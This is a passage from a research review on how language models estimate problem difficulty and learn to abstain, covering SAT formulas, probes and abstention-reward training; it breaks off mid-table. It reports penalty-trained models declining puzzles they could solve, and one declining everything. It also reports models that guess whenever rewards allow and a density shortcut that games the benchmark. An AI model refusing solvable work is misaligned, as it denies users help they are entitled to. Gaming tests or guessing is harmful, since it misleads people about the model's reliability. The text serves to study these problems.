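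Total tokens fell on the largest puzzles here too. Part of that drop is automatic, because a trial ends at the first mistake and earlier mistakes mean fewer tokens. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues therefore also looked at tokens per request, which fell as well. They interpret this second drop as implicit recognition that the puzzle was infeasible.

Their other Hanoi experiment makes that reading hard to accept. Two copies of the model took turns proposing moves and began to struggle at only 4 disks. They still used many tokens, often moving disks back and forth indefinitely without breaking a rule. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest that these copies believed the puzzle was solvable. If failing with few tokens shows that a model has recognized a hopeless puzzle, and failing with many shows that it believes the puzzle is solvable, then no token count could be evidence against the theory.

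A model may give a short, failed reply without estimating its chance of success. It may make an early mistake and not notice it, or skip the working and write out a list of moves from memory. Lawsen notes that models tend to go straight to the final list on large Hanoi puzzles. Recognition would be more plausible if the short replies also included admissions of failure or low stated confidence.

The River Crossing results showed the opposite pattern. When tested only on solvable puzzles, Gemini reliably solved those with up to 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat, where very few sequences of moves work, and it used the most tokens on those puzzles. Reasoning length therefore sometimes peaks and sometimes drops where a model does worst, so a short reply could mean that a puzzle is easy or that it is too hard for the model.

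Tower of Hanoi is also a poor choice for settling the question because there is only one puzzle for each number of disks, so an experimenter cannot compare a hard 8-disk puzzle with an easy one. With random formulas, the experimenter can draw many of the same length and see whether the model reasons differently on those it fails.

### Token counts on SAT formulas

Verma made part of this comparison with the Tseitin formulas described earlier, where a solver runs into many more conflicts on expanders than on ladders of similar size. Larger formulas have more clauses and usually cause more conflicts, so a model that writes more about longer formulas would appear to respond to how hard they are for the solver. Verma therefore measured the rank correlation between the number of tokens and the number of conflicts within each family, and then again after controlling for the number of clauses.

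For the reasoning model Nemotron 3 Ultra, the correlation on expanders fell from 0.33 to −0.01 after this correction. The three models without extended reasoning showed no consistent link either. In 8 of their 12 model-family combinations, the uncorrected correlation was between −0.3 and 0.3. The two strongest correlations, −0.58 and −0.61, were in the opposite direction to the one expected. Both came from ladders, where conflicts rose in step with the number of clauses, so the effects of the two could not be separated.

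Comparing the two kinds of formula directly gives these median token counts:

| Model | Expander (harder for solver) | Ladder (easier for solver) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 555 | 557 |
| Llama 4 | 1,223 | 1,387 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, 16,384-token budget | 8,385 | 9,998 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, 32,768-token budget, larger formulas | 19,976 | 17,889 |

Only the last row has the order that solver hardness would predict, and that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17). The medians exclude the longest replies, which reached the token limit.

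Those missing replies matter most for random unsatisfiable formulas. With the 16,384-token budget, all 28 of Nemotron's replies that contained a verdict on these formulas hit the limit, and only one of the 28 verdicts was right. For the solver Glucose, this was the easiest unsatisfiable family. (It's unclear how a reply that ran out of tokens came to contain a verdict. The program that extracted the verdicts may have picked up a line from unfinished reasoning.)

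Verma correctly concludes that token use does not consistently track solver hardness for these models. However, Nemotron used its entire token budget on the formulas where it did worst, while its verdicts on the satisfiable random formulas were all correct. Across these two groups, its reasoning length may therefore have tracked fairly well how hard the formulas were for Nemotron itself.

Long reasoning needn't involve any recognition of difficulty. A model that looks for a satisfying assignment by trial and error can stop when it finds one. On an unsatisfiable formula it never finds one, so it continues until its token budget runs out, even if there is a short proof of unsatisfiability. Long reasoning then shows only that the search hasn't succeeded yet. An outside observer could find this useful, but only after the model has used the tokens.

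### Length and human difficulty

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) compares the length of gpt-oss-20b's reasoning with the difficulty of mathematics competition problems from E2H-AMC, which are rated using students' results. The model wrote more on problems that students found hard, even when it could solve them reliably. This link was stronger at higher reasoning-effort settings.

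They conclude that length reflects human difficulty rather than the model's own risk of failure. The first half is better supported than the second, because the model also wrote more on problems it tended to fail, and that link grew stronger with effort too. Problems that are hard for people are often hard for models, so length could reflect both. The result is still a reason not to treat every long chain of reasoning as a sign that the model is likely to fail.

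### Linear probes

Activations have an advantage over length because researchers can record them before the model writes anything. At each layer, the model represents its current position in the text as a list of d numbers, often several thousand. A linear probe predicts some property of the problem from a weighted sum of these numbers:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i h_i$$

Here h₁ to h_d are the activations, and ŷ is the prediction, such as a difficulty rating. The researchers fit the weights w_i on problems whose difficulty they already know, without changing the model, then test the probe on new problems. Because a weighted sum is a simple calculation, a probe that works well shows that the activations contain the information in an accessible form.

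Lugoloobi and colleagues trained one set of probes to predict human difficulty and another to predict the model's own success rate over repeated attempts. They used activations from the end of the prompt. For comparison, they made the same predictions from the words in each problem, without using the model. These are the rank correlations between prediction and truth:

| Model | Human difficulty: activations | Human difficulty: words | Own success: activations | Own success: words |
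|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The probes predicted human difficulty much better than they predicted the model's own success, and the words alone showed the same pattern. Activations did better than words by 0.09 to 0.15 for human difficulty and by 0.15 to 0.19 for the model's success. So the activations contain information about the model's chances that isn't obvious from the wording, though a correlation of 0.40 to 0.64 leaves a lot unexplained.

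The decline from 0.58 to 0.40 as reasoning effort rises may be partly a measurement problem. gpt-oss-20b attempted each problem only five times. A problem it solves 90% of the time has a 59% chance of a perfect score, so as the model improves, more problems tie at five out of five and can't be ranked by difficulty. The word-based predictions also got worse, which is consistent with this explanation. The decline may also be partly real, because the activations at the end of the prompt can't include what the model will discover in thousands of tokens of reasoning.

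*LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025), an earlier study by two of the same researchers, probed 60 models and found a similar contrast. The best correlation was 0.88 for human difficulty on competition mathematics, but only 0.58 for difficulty ratings based on other language models' results. The model-based ratings were for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, so the gap may come from the problems as well as from who attempted them.

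### Stopping before a failure

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Before You Fail*, report a much stronger signal. They labelled mathematics questions by whether each of four open reasoning models solved them, then trained linear classifiers on the activations at the last token of the question, before any reasoning had started. The classifiers distinguished solved from unsolved questions with 97% to 99% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

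This figure applies to a mixture of benchmarks. If some are much easier than others, a classifier can do well by recognizing which benchmark a question came from. When Zhang, Fu and colleagues trained and tested within one benchmark, accuracy was 89% to 96% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects, and 70% to 89% on GSM8K. Predictions based only on a question's source were 63% to 67% accurate on the mixture, so source alone doesn't explain the result. But the drop on GSM8K suggests that questions of similar difficulty are harder to tell apart.

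They also trained classifiers on Humanity's Last Exam and applied them to GSM8K and a mathematics competition, where the classifiers caught 90% to 100% of the questions that the models failed. This figure isn't enough to show that the classifiers detect failure in general, because it leaves out false alarms, and a classifier that flagged every question would score 100%.

The researchers then used these signals to stop unproductive reasoning. One monitor used the activations. The other read the reasoning as the model wrote it and compared how often confident phrases ("I think that's it") and uncertain ones ("I might be wrong") appeared. When a monitor predicted failure, the system made the model give a short outline of a possible approach instead of a full attempt. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the better monitor for each model produced these savings:

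| Model | Better monitor | Tokens saved on failed questions | Tokens saved on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | phrases | 62.7% | 20.8% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | activations | 69.7% | 16.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | activations | 86.2% | 42.4% |
| QwQ-32B | activations | 93.6% | 27.9% |

The headline savings of 62.7% to 93.6% count only questions the models got wrong. Users also ask questions the models can answer, and over all questions the savings were 16% to 42%. That is still a good result for a simple classifier, since accuracy fell by at most about 3 percentage points.

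### Activations on SAT puzzles

Researchers can also follow activations while a model reasons. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, did this for programming, mathematics and 500 satisfiability puzzles from SATBench, with 4 to 45 clauses each. They treated the activations at one layer as a point in space that moves as the model writes, and measured how direct its path was:

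$$D = \frac{\lVert h_T - h_0 \rVert}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - h_{t-1} \rVert}$$

D is the straight-line distance from start to finish divided by the distance travelled. Someone who walks 3 km east and then 4 km north travels 7 km and ends up 5 km from the start, so D is 5/7, or about 0.71.

Longer paths tend to be less direct simply because they are longer. If every step went in a random direction, D would shrink roughly as 1/√T, so a path four times as long would be half as direct. Models write more on harder problems, and their paths on those problems were less direct. When Gjølbye and colleagues corrected for length, the relationship reversed, and harder problems had more direct paths than their length would predict.

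On the satisfiability puzzles, the median corrected correlation between difficulty and directness was 0.26 for six reasoning models and 0.24 for the ordinary models paired with them. Training to reason therefore made little difference on these puzzles, unlike in programming, where the medians were 0.41 and −0.04.

These correlations are modest, and the directness measure depends on the correction for length. Two of the alternative corrections agreed poorly with the main one. The analysis also based each puzzle's difficulty on the results of 32 models, and for the satisfiability puzzles it considered only whether their verdicts were right. So the paths contain some information about which puzzles are hard for models in general, but the analysis doesn't show that they can be used to predict which puzzles a particular model will fail.

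### Information that a model contains and information that it uses

A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information the probe finds. For example, the activations for a random formula very likely contain its approximate length, because the model has just read it. If the model fails most long formulas, a probe could predict its failures well from length alone. The link between length and failure would then be in the probe's weights, which the researchers fitted to the model's successes and failures.

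In the early-stopping experiment, classifiers could predict failure with 97% to 99% accuracy, yet the four models never abstained on the questions they failed. Prompting them to admit when a problem was too hard made no difference, although a similar prompt led some models to refuse in the Countdown tests. Even with the activation monitor in place, the models did not produce the admission themselves. The system inserted the words "This question is beyond my capability boundary" at the start of the answer, and the model continued from there.

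Researchers can test whether a model uses a piece of information by changing it and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes, as Kumaran and colleagues did with Gemma's activations. Lugoloobi and Russell did something similar for difficulty, shifting the activations of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B along the direction that their probe used for human difficulty. A shift towards "easy" made the model's answers shorter and more accurate, and it wrote more code. A shift towards "hard" mostly made it less accurate.

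The direction clearly affects what this model does, but the gain in accuracy is hard to explain if only the model's estimate of difficulty changed. In one example, the unshifted model repeated one meaningless word until it ran out of tokens, while the shifted model solved the problem. The shift may have helped mainly by preventing such loops.

Gjølbye and colleagues ran a more careful version on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. While the model worked on programming problems, they shifted its activations along the difficulty direction by varying amounts and compared the effects with those of equal-sized shifts in random directions. Average reasoning length changed by no more than about 5%, and shifts along the difficulty direction affected neither length nor the directness of the path more than the random shifts did.

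They also removed the difficulty information from the activations and found that the link between difficulty and directness remained. That test is less convincing than the pushes, because removing a few directions out of 3,584 hardly changes any distance along the path. A probe could read difficulty from this model's activations, but pushing the activations to change the probe's reading did not change how long the model reasoned. They did not run these tests on the satisfiability puzzles, so it is still unknown whether a model uses difficulty information when it works on a formula.

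## Can models be trained to decline problems beyond them?

Some models answer questions they will get wrong even though their activations predict the failure. One likely reason is the reward used in training. Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes rewarded replies more likely. The reward, like the score on most benchmarks, is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including declining to answer. A guess can therefore raise the reward but never lower it, so training favours guessing even when the model has little chance of being right.

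A three-way reward gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −λ for a wrong answer. By the abstention rule given earlier, answering has a higher expected reward than declining only if the chance of success exceeds λ/(1 + λ).

Stating a penalty for wrong answers in the prompt is not enough to make models decline reliably. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 models from 2024 and 2025 that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer and gain 1 for a right one. On 1,273 medical exam questions, no model declined any of them at any penalty, although each got between 6% and 36% wrong. On graduate-level science questions, the penalty led some models to decline more often, and GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5% to 21%.

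### Knights and knaves

Mohamadi and colleagues therefore put the penalty into training, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. Their main test used puzzles about an island of knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The solver must work out who is which from what the islanders say. Each puzzle is a small constraint problem with one true-or-false variable per islander. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 puzzles with five to seven islanders, once for each of six penalties.

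With no penalty, the model almost never declined and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, wrong answers fell to 3% or less. These models declined 5% to 15% of the easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of the hard ones. With a penalty of 20, the model declined everything.

The models were also giving up on puzzles within reach. A third of the puzzles were hard, and the model trained without a penalty solved 84% of all puzzles, so it can have failed at most about half of the hard ones. It solved one puzzle in 84% of its attempts, yet the model trained with a penalty of 1 declined that puzzle 53% of the time, when it should have answered at any confidence above 50%. (The penalized model may have become a weaker solver, which would make some of this caution appropriate.)

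The model trained with a penalty of 1 declined 19.5% of the puzzles at first. When the researchers repeated each declined puzzle up to 64 times, until the model gave an answer, it still declined only 0.5% of all the puzzles. Of the 19 percentage points that turned into answers, 15 were correct. This suggests that "I don't know" often meant that one attempt had got stuck, and much less often that the puzzle was beyond the model. The models' own explanations fit this, as 59% of the 44 that the researchers examined cited time or effort, such as "This is taking too long". That was a sensible reason to stop, because replies were limited to 4,096 tokens and exceeding the limit carried an even larger penalty than a wrong answer.

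### What a higher penalty buys

Mohamadi and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics:

| Penalty λ | Confidence needed | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
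| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 0 to 1 eliminated almost half of the wrong answers and reduced correct answers by less than one point. Raising it from 5 to 10 reduced correct answers by 19 points and wrong ones by only about 2.5. That trade is worthwhile if a mistake does ten times as much harm as a correct answer does good, but not if the ratio is much lower.

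An alternative is to train a model to state a calibrated confidence and decline whenever that confidence falls below the threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues found that the two approaches performed similarly at low penalties. At a penalty of 10, the confidence-based model had to decline 55% of the problems to reach about the same error rate as the other model.

### Models that hardly ever refuse

The three-way reward has a weakness that shows up in GRPO, the training algorithm that Guan and colleagues used on the Countdown number puzzles. GRPO has the model attempt each problem several times and scores each attempt against the rest of its group:

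$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

R_i is the reward for attempt i, and attempts with a positive A_i become more likely. Suppose one attempt in four succeeds and the other three give wrong answers. With rewards of 1 and 0, A_i is 1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. Rewards of 1 and −1 give the same values. The penalty for wrong answers has no effect until at least one attempt in a group is a refusal, and some models almost never refuse.

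Guan and colleagues solved this by turning failed attempts into refusals. They gave correct answers a reward of +1, refusals 0 and wrong answers −1. Whenever an attempt ended in a wrong answer, they kept the reasoning, replaced the answer with an apology for not solving the problem, and had the model summarize its progress. They added this rewritten attempt to the training data alongside the original. Unlike the reply they suggested for the target 0.3, the apology contains no false claim about the numbers.

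The table gives the share of puzzles solved and, among the failures, the share that were wrong answers instead of refusals. The models were trained only on Countdown. "Supervised" means trained to imitate a fixed set of correct solutions and suitable refusals.

| Model | Training | Countdown: solved | Countdown: failures without refusal | Sudoku: solved | Sudoku: failures without refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
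| Qwen3-8B | none | 59.7% | 65.5% | 46.9% | 89.4% |
| | reward only | 62.7% | 99.0% | 44.6% | 86.0% |
| | supervised | 59.1% | 17.0% | 0% | 5.0% |
| | reward and rewriting | 61.0% | 7.0% | 46.3% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | none | 63.3% | 78.6% | 50.8% | 80.5% |
| | reward only | 68.2% | 23.0% | 48.4% | 79.0% |
| | supervised | 63.1% | 15.0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| | reward and rewriting | 67.3% | 1.0% | 44.9% | 36.0% |

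On Countdown, the full method almost eliminated wrong answers without reducing accuracy. With the reward alone, the 8B model refused less often than before training, but the 14B model learned to refuse.

On Sudoku, the 14B model's accuracy fell by 5.9 points. Refusals may not be the cause, because ordinary training on Countdown, with no reward for refusing, lowered its Sudoku accuracy by 7.1 points. The supervised models learned to refuse but not when to refuse, since they refused more than 90% of the Sudoku puzzles and solved none.

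### Contradictory problems

Both methods assume that every problem has an answer. Peng and colleagues include problems that have none, so they use two separate replies, "unsolvable" and "beyond my capabilities". They built the unsolvable problems by, for instance, walling off a junction that every route through a maze has to use, or choosing numbers that an exhaustive search showed could not make 24.

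A correct answer or a correct "unsolvable" earned 1, a wrong answer 0, and a false "unsolvable" −0.5. The reward for admitting incapacity depended on β, the share of the model's attempts at that problem that were correct:

$$R = k(\tau - \beta)$$

Here k is a fixed weight and τ a target accuracy. On a solvable problem, answering earns about β on average, so admitting incapacity pays when k(τ − β) > β, or

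$$\beta < \frac{k\tau}{1+k}$$

If k = 1 and τ = 0.4, for example, the model should give up on problems it solves less than 20% of the time.

Over 320 training steps, Qwen3-4B went from solving 43% of the solvable problems to 69%, and from detecting 39% of the contradictory ones to 88%. To see what the contradictory examples contributed, Peng and colleagues trained shorter versions with and without them, and with and without the penalty for a false "unsolvable". These are the shares of contradictory problems that each version detected:

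| Contradictory examples | Penalty | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 68.8% | 62.6% |
| no | yes | 4.2% | 44.4% |
| yes | no | 85.0% | 84.8% |
| yes | yes | 74.2% | 81.5% |

The collapse to 4.2% makes sense. If every training problem has a solution, "unsolvable" is always wrong, and a model penalized for that answer learns to stop giving it. The same could happen with SAT. *SATURN* generates only satisfiable formulas, so its training never rewards the answer "unsatisfiable".

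High detection rates can also be misleading. After the full training, the 1.7B model called 95% of the blocked easy mazes unsolvable, but it solved none of the easy mazes that had a route, so it may have been calling mazes unsolvable whether or not they had a route. Training barely raised the rate at which Qwen3-4B admitted incapacity, from 5.9% of replies to 6.9%. On competition mathematics it never admitted incapacity, although it failed 30% of the solvable problems and missed about 60% of the contradictory ones.

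### Declining at a requested threshold

Homework help and medical advice call for different thresholds for declining to answer, and training a separate model for each is expensive. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model with varying penalties stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate on mathematics varied by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalty, compared with 34 points for the separately trained models.

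Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, had little more success with Qwen3-14B on factual questions. They trained it at requested thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%, then tested it at 65% and 85%. Raising the requested threshold from 65% to 85% lowered the share of trivia questions it answered by only 2 percentage points. The share fell by as much for a control model whose training reward ignored the threshold. Terven and colleagues point to the same obstacle as in Countdown, which is that when every attempt in a group is an answer, changing the threshold shifts all the rewards equally and so doesn't affect how the attempts compare. With three training runs per method, their results neither establish a benefit nor rule one out.

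Training a separate scorer to decide which answers to release, without changing the model, worked better. On trivia questions, the scorer released 31% of answers with an error rate of 14.5%, whereas a filter based on the original model's confidence released 20% with an error rate of 23%. On a second set of questions, the scorer still did worse than releasing nothing.

Two papers from late 2026 address this directly. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports the first successful training of a single model to follow an accuracy target stated in the prompt. The target applies to all the answered questions together, which is a looser standard than a threshold for each question. A model that is right 90% of the time can meet an 85% target while answering every question, including those it cannot solve. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026)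 rewards a model's confidence scores jointly across a set of questions, using an abstention threshold set by the chosen risk tolerance.

### Limits or surface marks?

A model could produce most of these results without learning anything about its own limits. In the knights-and-knaves experiment, Mohamadi and colleagues sorted the puzzles into easy and hard by how many nested "if" statements they had and whether they used "if and only if", both of which are visible in the text. A model that declined whenever it read "if and only if" would show much the same contrast between easy and hard puzzles.

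For some kinds of abstention, it is appropriate for a model to rely on the text. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, trained small models to stop once they noticed that a question lacked necessary information. The right reply in such cases depends only on the question, as with the drug dose for a dog of unknown weight.

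The best evidence against the objection is that refusals stay selective on unfamiliar material. Mohamadi and colleagues trained models on medical questions with a median length of about 10 words, then tested them on case descriptions with a median length of 114 words. A model that had learned to treat long questions as hard should have declined most of the case descriptions. With a penalty of 1, the trained model answered 76% of them, compared with 54% of new short questions. With a penalty of 5, it answered few questions of either kind, but about 86% of its answers were correct on both.

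The Countdown models also chose reasonably well what to refuse on other tasks. Qwen3-8B's scores imply that its refusals on Sudoku rose from about 6% to 31%. (The printed refusal rates are somewhat higher and don't fit the other scores.) Its accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, whereas making the extra refusals at random would have lowered it by about 12. On graduate-level science questions, its refusals rose from almost none to about 19%, and its accuracy fell by 1.5 points instead of the 11 expected from random refusals.

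So something more general than the look of a Countdown puzzle carried over, but it may be a sense of what is hard for language models in general. Mohamadi and colleagues came closer to testing whether a model recognizes its own limits. They took the 154 mathematics problems that the model trained with a penalty of 1 usually declined, and checked how the unpenalized version did on them. It solved 34%, compared with 88.5% of all the problems. The trained model therefore tended to decline problems that were harder for the unpenalized version, but a model that declined whatever most models find hard would also have passed this check.

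Transfer would answer the objection better if the model still declined new problems beyond it when their surface features were misleading, as in the cipher puzzles described earlier, where the hard version has the shorter text. It would also answer the objection better if two models with different strengths went through the same refusal training and each then declined the unfamiliar problems that it fails but the other solves.

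A third test is possible because training moves the competence boundary. *SATURN* raised a 7-billion-parameter model's single-attempt success rate on formulas with 5 variables and 15 clauses from 39% to 85%. By the one-half standard, those formulas went from beyond its competence to well within it. A smaller model rose from 37% to 70% on formulas with only 5 clauses, but a random assignment satisfies about half of those. A model that had learned to decline 15-clause formulas before this training would now decline problems it can solve.

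While refusal training continues, a model can adjust which problems it declines as its ability changes. With a penalty of 10, the knights-and-knaves model declined 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 but only about 10% by step 300. Peng and colleagues raise τ during training so that admitting incapacity remains advantageous as the model improves. None of these experiments ran the harder test, which is to improve a model's solving without any further refusal training and see whether it stops declining the problems it has just learned to solve.

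## How should a test built on random constraint problems be run?

Most published experiments measure only part of difficulty awareness. Some collect forecasts but run each problem once, some count refusals without stating the penalty for a mistake, and most of the SAT studies don't collect confidence ratings. Random formulas would let a tester measure all of these on the same instances. The protocol below is a proposal. Most of its parts come from published studies, but nobody appears to have run them together.

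### Why correct verdicts mislead

Nearly all random formulas with 50 variables are satisfiable at density 3, but fewer than one in 200 are satisfiable at density 6. A model can therefore get almost every verdict right at both densities by dividing the number of clauses by the number of variables.

A model could score well using only the density of each formula. Given equal numbers of formulas at densities 3, 4.27 and 6, it could answer "satisfiable" with 100% confidence at density 3 and "unsatisfiable" with 100% confidence at density 6. At 4.27, where about half the formulas are satisfiable, it could guess at random and report 50% confidence. It would get 83% of verdicts right, with a calibration error of about zero and an AUROC of 0.90. Its accuracy would even dip near the threshold, as it might if the model were trying to solve the formulas and those were harder, though it would never have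 assigned a value to a variable. Verma warns that a model can reproduce the familiar curve in this way.

The main task should use only satisfiable formulas, tell the model that they are satisfiable, and require it to produce a satisfying assignment. If the model doesn't know whether a solution exists, a forecast of 30% could mean "this formula probably has no solution" or "I probably can't find the solution", and a reply of "I could not find it" is ambiguous in the same way.

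Unsatisfiable formulas need a separate task, because they have no proof as short as a satisfying assignment. Zhao and colleagues tried asking for a minimal set of clauses whose removal makes the formula satisfiable. o3-mini managed this 44% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 41%, far more often than they could isolate a minimal contradiction. But if an assignment violates only one clause, that clause is a correct answer, and a model can find such an assignment by trial and error without establishing that the formula is unsatisfiable. For small formulas, a tester could require a full case analysis, in which every branch ends in a violated clause, and have a program check each branch. These analyses soon become too long to write out, so for larger formulas the tester can score only the verdict. The tester should do this on matched pairs and report the results separately from the witness results.

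### Step 1: draw the formulas

The tester generates random formulas for a grid of sizes and densities. *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026) describes RandCSPBench, a grid used to train neural networks to solve SAT, which crosses 21 densities from 3.0 to 5.0 with five sizes from 16 to 256 variables. A test of a language model needs fewer combinations, perhaps four sizes and four densities, but it should use fresh formulas, since published ones may be in the model's training data. A pilot run can find the range of sizes over which the model goes from nearly always succeeding to nearly always failing.

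For the witness task, a solver is used to select satisfiable formulas from random draws at densities between about 3 and 4.3. The verdict task uses matched pairs near the threshold. One method, from the G4SATBench collection, adds clauses until the formula becomes unsatisfiable, as checked by a solver, then flips one literal in the last clause to make it satisfiable. The two formulas have the same length and density. But the tester can't choose that density in advance, so it is simpler to start with an unsatisfiable formula from the right cell and look for a flip that makes it satisfiable.

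This works only where the formula is close to satisfiable. A single flip can repair an unsatisfiable formula only if some assignment violates exactly one of its clauses. The expected number of such assignments is

$$2^n \cdot m \cdot \tfrac{1}{8}\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{m-1}$$

With 50 variables at density 6, this is about 0.19, so at most about a fifth of these formulas can have a partner. With 100 variables, it is below 0.002.

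The satisfiable partner is also unusual because it probably has fewer solutions than an ordinary satisfiable formula of the same size. Every solution to it must violate the original clause, since otherwise that solution would also satisfy the original, unsatisfiable formula. This fixes the values of the clause's three variables. The witness task should therefore not use formulas from the pairs.

### Step 2: record the cost for several solvers

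The tester runs each formula through several solvers and records conflicts, decisions and running time. Satisfiable formulas need several runs with different random seeds, because a solver can finish quickly by a lucky guess.

After the main runs with Glucose, Verma ran five other clause-learning solvers on all 245 formulas in the scaling set. For each formula, all six solvers gave the same label, which is a useful check on the answer key. The larger expander formulas were harder than the ladders for all six, but the size of the gap varied. From 36 variables upward, the smallest ratio of expander to ladder conflicts was 7, while one solver's median ratio was 165. The difficulty ranking is therefore more reliable than the size of the gap. All six solvers work in broadly the same way, so the tester should add a different kind, such as one that handles parity constraints.

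### Step 3: measure the model's own success rate

The model attempts each formula 20 times, with enough randomness in its word choice for the attempts to differ. If its true success rate is s, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{20}}$$

which is at most 0.11. Five attempts would give up to 0.22, too coarse to distinguish a formula that the model solves 40% of the time from one it solves 60% of the time.

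Kumaran and colleagues also ran each question 20 times to measure its difficulty, but they shuffled the answer options each time to separate the question's difficulty from the effect of its layout. In this test, the text should stay the same in all 20 attempts because the forecast will be about that text.

Sixteen cells with 50 formulas each and 20 attempts per formula require 16,000 attempts, or up to 512 million tokens at 32,000 tokens per attempt. The tester can reduce this by first making five attempts per formula, then running the other 15 only in cells with both successes and failures. The tester should make this choice for whole cells, because selecting individual formulas by their first results would favour those with lucky or unlucky starts.

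### Step 4: ask in separate sessions

The tester collects three kinds of report in fresh sessions, so that nothing the model writes in one affects another.

To get the forecast, the tester shows the model the formula, states the token budget and tools available for solving it, defines success, and asks for the probability of success. Reasoning should be off or limited to a few hundred tokens during the forecast, so that the model can't solve the formula first.

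The tester can measure the model's confidence in a finished answer during the 20 attempts by asking how confident it is after each answer. These sessions should not offer the option to abstain, because that option could influence the model's confidence.

In the third kind of session, abstaining earns a stated reward t, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of success exceeds t. The tester should use at least two values of t, such as 0.5 and 0.9, because a high abstention rate at one value doesn't show whether the model is responding to the reward. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tried this rule on factual questions with 12 checkpoints of small open models. At t = 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line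 in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points, which shows that the models were responding to the wording and ignoring the reward.

Moon recommends reporting how often a model abstains, whether its decisions respond to the threshold t, and which questions it answers. A simple check of the second is that a model that declines a question at t = 0.5 should also decline it at t = 0.9. Without the extra line, one checkpoint failed this check on up to 40% of questions.

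A model may abstain badly because it misjudges its chances or because it doesn't apply the abstention rule. To separate these causes, Moon gave models a candidate answer and the probability that it was correct, then asked whether to submit it or abstain. On a scale where ignoring the threshold scores 0 and following it exactly scores 1, the average was 0.037. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence? (2026)* likewise found that telling models to use their stated confidence to avoid the penalty hardly changed their behaviour. The tester should therefore also calculate the score each model would have received if a program had applied the threshold to its confidence. A model that would have scored much higher this way has useful information about its limits but fails to act on it.

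If the confidence needs rescaling first, the tester should fit the correction on other formulas from the same grid. When Moon fitted a correction on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the program did worse at t = 0.75 than the models did when they chose for themselves with the "I abstain" line.

### Step 5: score against the model first and the solver second

The main score compares the forecasts and abstentions with the model's own success rates. It should not rely on one earlier answer, because a model's answer can change with the setting. In a game from *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025), models gave a different answer than before on nearly 30% of the questions they chose to answer.

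The second score compares the same reports with solver conflicts. A model that does well only on this score could help decide whether a solver is likely to finish, but it would judge its own unaided work poorly.

A model's confidence in a finished answer should meet a higher standard than its forecast of whether it will succeed. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated questions whose chances of a correct answer were spread evenly from 0 to 1. A confidence estimate that gave each question's chance and ignored the answer had an AUROC of 0.83 and almost no calibration error. That is the best a forecast can do with such a spread, but it is mediocre for confidence in a witness, because the model can check the witness. The tester can remove the effect of difficulty by comparing valid and invalid assignments that the model produced for the *same* formula. If the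 model checks its work, its confidence should almost always be higher for the valid ones.

### An invented example

As an invented example, suppose a model receives 300 satisfiable formulas at density 4.2, 100 each with 20, 40 and 60 variables. Its average success rates at those sizes are 80%, 50% and 20%. Within each size, its success rate is 15 percentage points above the average on half the formulas and 15 points below it on the other half. At 40 variables, for example, the two rates are 65% and 35%.

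The model's forecasts also average 80%, 50% and 20%, so they look very accurate. Each forecast is 5 points above or below the average for its size, but these differences are unrelated to which formulas are easier. The correlation between forecast and true success rate is 0.84 across all 300 formulas but zero within each size.

The table compares this model with a rule that uses only the size and with an ideal forecaster that uses each formula's success rate. The figures are AUROCs for predicting the outcomes of single attempts.

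| Forecaster | All formulas | 20 variables | 40 variables | 60 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
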